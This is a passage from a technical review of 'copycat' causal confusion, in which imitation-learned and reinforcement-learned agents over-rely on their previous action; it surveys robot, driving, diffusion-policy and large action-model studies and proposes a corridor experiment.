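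They also point to another group's driving experiment that compared policies with and without the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted the expert better, but it drove 145 units of distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 269 units and 3.4 collisions for the policy without it. A history of positions contains more than past actions, so this result fits the copycat explanation but doesn't rule out others.

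Wen and colleagues gave their policies a simulated robot's joint positions at the current and previous steps. This input didn't include the last action directly, but a network can often infer it from the two sets of positions. To measure copying, they trained a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for a running robot called HalfCheetah and 38 times smaller for Humanoid.

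They then trained policies to keep as little information as possible about the last action in their internal features, beyond what the last action shared with the correct next action. An opposing network tried to recover the last action from those features, and the policy learned to make that difficult. The method also limited the total information in the features. The table shows average reward per episode.

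| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, recurrent network | Two frames, new method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | −311 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 367 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −75 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 190 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

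The second frame helped in five of the six tasks, so history was useful even to policies that copied too much. Recurrence did not solve the copying problem. Limiting the features without the opposing network also raised rewards, so the last action wasn't the only distraction. In Hopper, however, a version with only the opposing network had ten times the prediction error of the ordinary two-frame policy on held-out data but earned more than twice the reward.

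Some newer policies depend too little on their previous action. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test with *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by refining random noise. Older policies that predict one best action again copied the previous action too much, but the diffusion policies' actions depended on it far less than the expert's did. Training the diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions brought this dependence close to the expert's and improved performance.

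In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that long histories did little harm to diffusion policies that had enough data and a suitable architecture. When long-history policies failed, it was mostly because they handled objects badly, not because they lost track of earlier events. According to the paper, nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

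### Removing actions from a large action model

The copycat problem also appears in much larger models. Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, trained networks to predict the next action in 894 million recorded steps from 432 tasks, including robot control and video games. Their main model, a recent development of the LSTM called xLSTM, received observations, rewards and the total reward still to come. They left out past actions because including them made performance worse.

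Their detailed comparison used a transformer. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, a context of more than one step hurt performance when it included actions and helped when it didn't. Across all 432 tasks, the average score stayed near 0.3 at every context length when the context included actions. Without actions, it rose from about 0.3 with one step to 0.7 with 50. Schmied and colleagues ran only one training run per context length on the full set, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. The xLSTM without actions improved similarly, from 0.4 to 0.8.

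They attribute the result to copying. Models that received past actions became overconfident, which hurt performance most when their first few actions were poor. The smoothness of the recorded actions partly supports this explanation. The average squared difference between consecutive actions was 0.08 in Meta-World and 0.2 in DMControl, another set of robot tasks, the two domains where longer contexts with actions hurt performance. In Composuite, where the difference was 2.1, longer contexts tended to help even with actions. Mimicgen had the smoothest actions, at 0.015, but every model did poorly there, so its results are hard to interpret.

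Results for tasks with discrete actions are less clear. According to the main text, removing actions from the context made no difference. In the appendix, however, final scores in the Atari and Procgen games were considerably worse with actions than without, although longer contexts helped even when they contained actions. Including actions may therefore hurt performance beyond tasks with smooth robot movements.

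### What the hidden-state plots show

If a network depends heavily on the agent's last action, its hidden states might group by that action. Schlegel and colleagues looked for such groups in Ring World. After training, they recorded 1,000 steps of hidden states and reduced them to two dimensions with *t-SNE*, a method designed to keep similar points close together. They colored the points once by the agent's position on the ring and once by its last action.

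In the run where the additive network did best, both it and the multiplicative network separated hidden states by previous action. The additive network also grouped them by position, but Schlegel and colleagues describe it as "hyper-focused on action". The multiplicative network grouped hidden states for the same position together, with only minor separation by action. In a more typical run, the additive network did not separate positions at all.

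These plots provide very little evidence about memory. The network has just received the last action as an input, so its hidden states should separate somewhat by action even without training. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot can also be misleading, and each plot shows a single run. Most importantly, the agent in Ring World moves at random, so its actions can't store an earlier event, however strongly they affect the hidden state.

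### From imitation to reinforcement learning

A driving agent that copies its last action scores almost perfectly in imitation training because its mistakes don't affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the same agent would stay stopped at a green light and earn no reward. Exploration would occasionally make it release the brake, and the reward for driving on would strengthen that choice. The last-action input would also come from the agent itself during training, as it does afterward.

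*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) provides some evidence of this correction in language models playing bandits. Before fine-tuning, the models tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in their context. When that action had appeared up to ten times, they chose it about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 35% but didn't eliminate the habit. However, these models had first learned to predict text, and an agent that learns only from reward may never pick up the habit.

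The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that agents learning from reward can still pick up misleading correlations, even though they try actions for themselves. The risk is greater for agents that learn from recordings, since they can't test what other actions would have done. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) found that the problem shrank in such agents as training went on, and shrank faster when the algorithm chose which recorded examples to learn from.

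The copycat results are also hard to apply here because an agent can repeat an action without storing an event in it. One agent might hop all the way down the corridor because it saw a north cue, while another hops out of habit and then guesses at the junction. Both agents' actions are highly predictable, so Wen and colleagues' measure would give them the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the action depends on the cue and whether the turn depends on the action.

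### Agents that learn from reward

Robots that learn to walk by reinforcement learning often receive their last action, and sometimes their reward gives them a good reason to use it. In *SleepWalking* (2026), which trains legged robots to walk without cameras, the previous action is an input and the reward includes a penalty for changing actions abruptly. Suppose an agent loses $c(a-a^*)^2$ for missing the ideal action $a^*$ and $\lambda(a-a_{t-1})^2$ for departing from its last one. Considering only the current step, its best choice is

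$$a_t = \frac{c\,a^* + \lambda\,a_{t-1}}{c+\lambda}.$$

If $c$ is four times $\lambda$, the last action gets a weight of 0.2. Older actions also have some influence, because each action depends partly on the one before, but that influence falls to 0.04 after two steps and 0.008 after three. A penalty like this makes an agent use the action loop, but in this example the loop preserves very little of the past.

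The largest reported effect comes from *Acrobotics* (2025), where a four-legged robot learned to cross a simulated obstacle course. When its previous action was replaced with zeros throughout training, the robot completed 18.65% of the course. When a much larger input containing its recent history was replaced instead, it completed 88.18%. Here too, the reward penalized changes of action, so the robot had an immediate use for its previous action that was unrelated to old events.

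Other results are mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a two-legged robot learned less well without its history of actions, with the same network and training method. *Observation Space Matters* (2020) tested whether giving simulated robots their previous action as an input would slow learning and found no noticeable effect.

All of these studies compare what agents learn with different inputs. They don't test whether a trained agent uses its last action to carry an earlier event, and there is little direct evidence on this from reinforcement learning. One of the closest cases is the LSTM agent that Déletang and colleagues pushed across a corridor. It followed its hidden state rather than the record in its position, but the study didn't involve a record in its last action.

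The hop-and-stride corridor would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train recurrent agents with the last-action input, using several corridor lengths and backpropagation cutoffs, and then change that input from "hop" to "stride" just before the junction. If the shorter learning path matters most, more agents should turn the wrong way when the cutoff is short. If the difficulty of discovering the loop matters more, few agents should turn the wrong way in long corridors, whatever the cutoff. In that case, a small penalty for switching between hopping and striding should make the loop more common, because the agents would already be repeating their actions to avoid the penalty.
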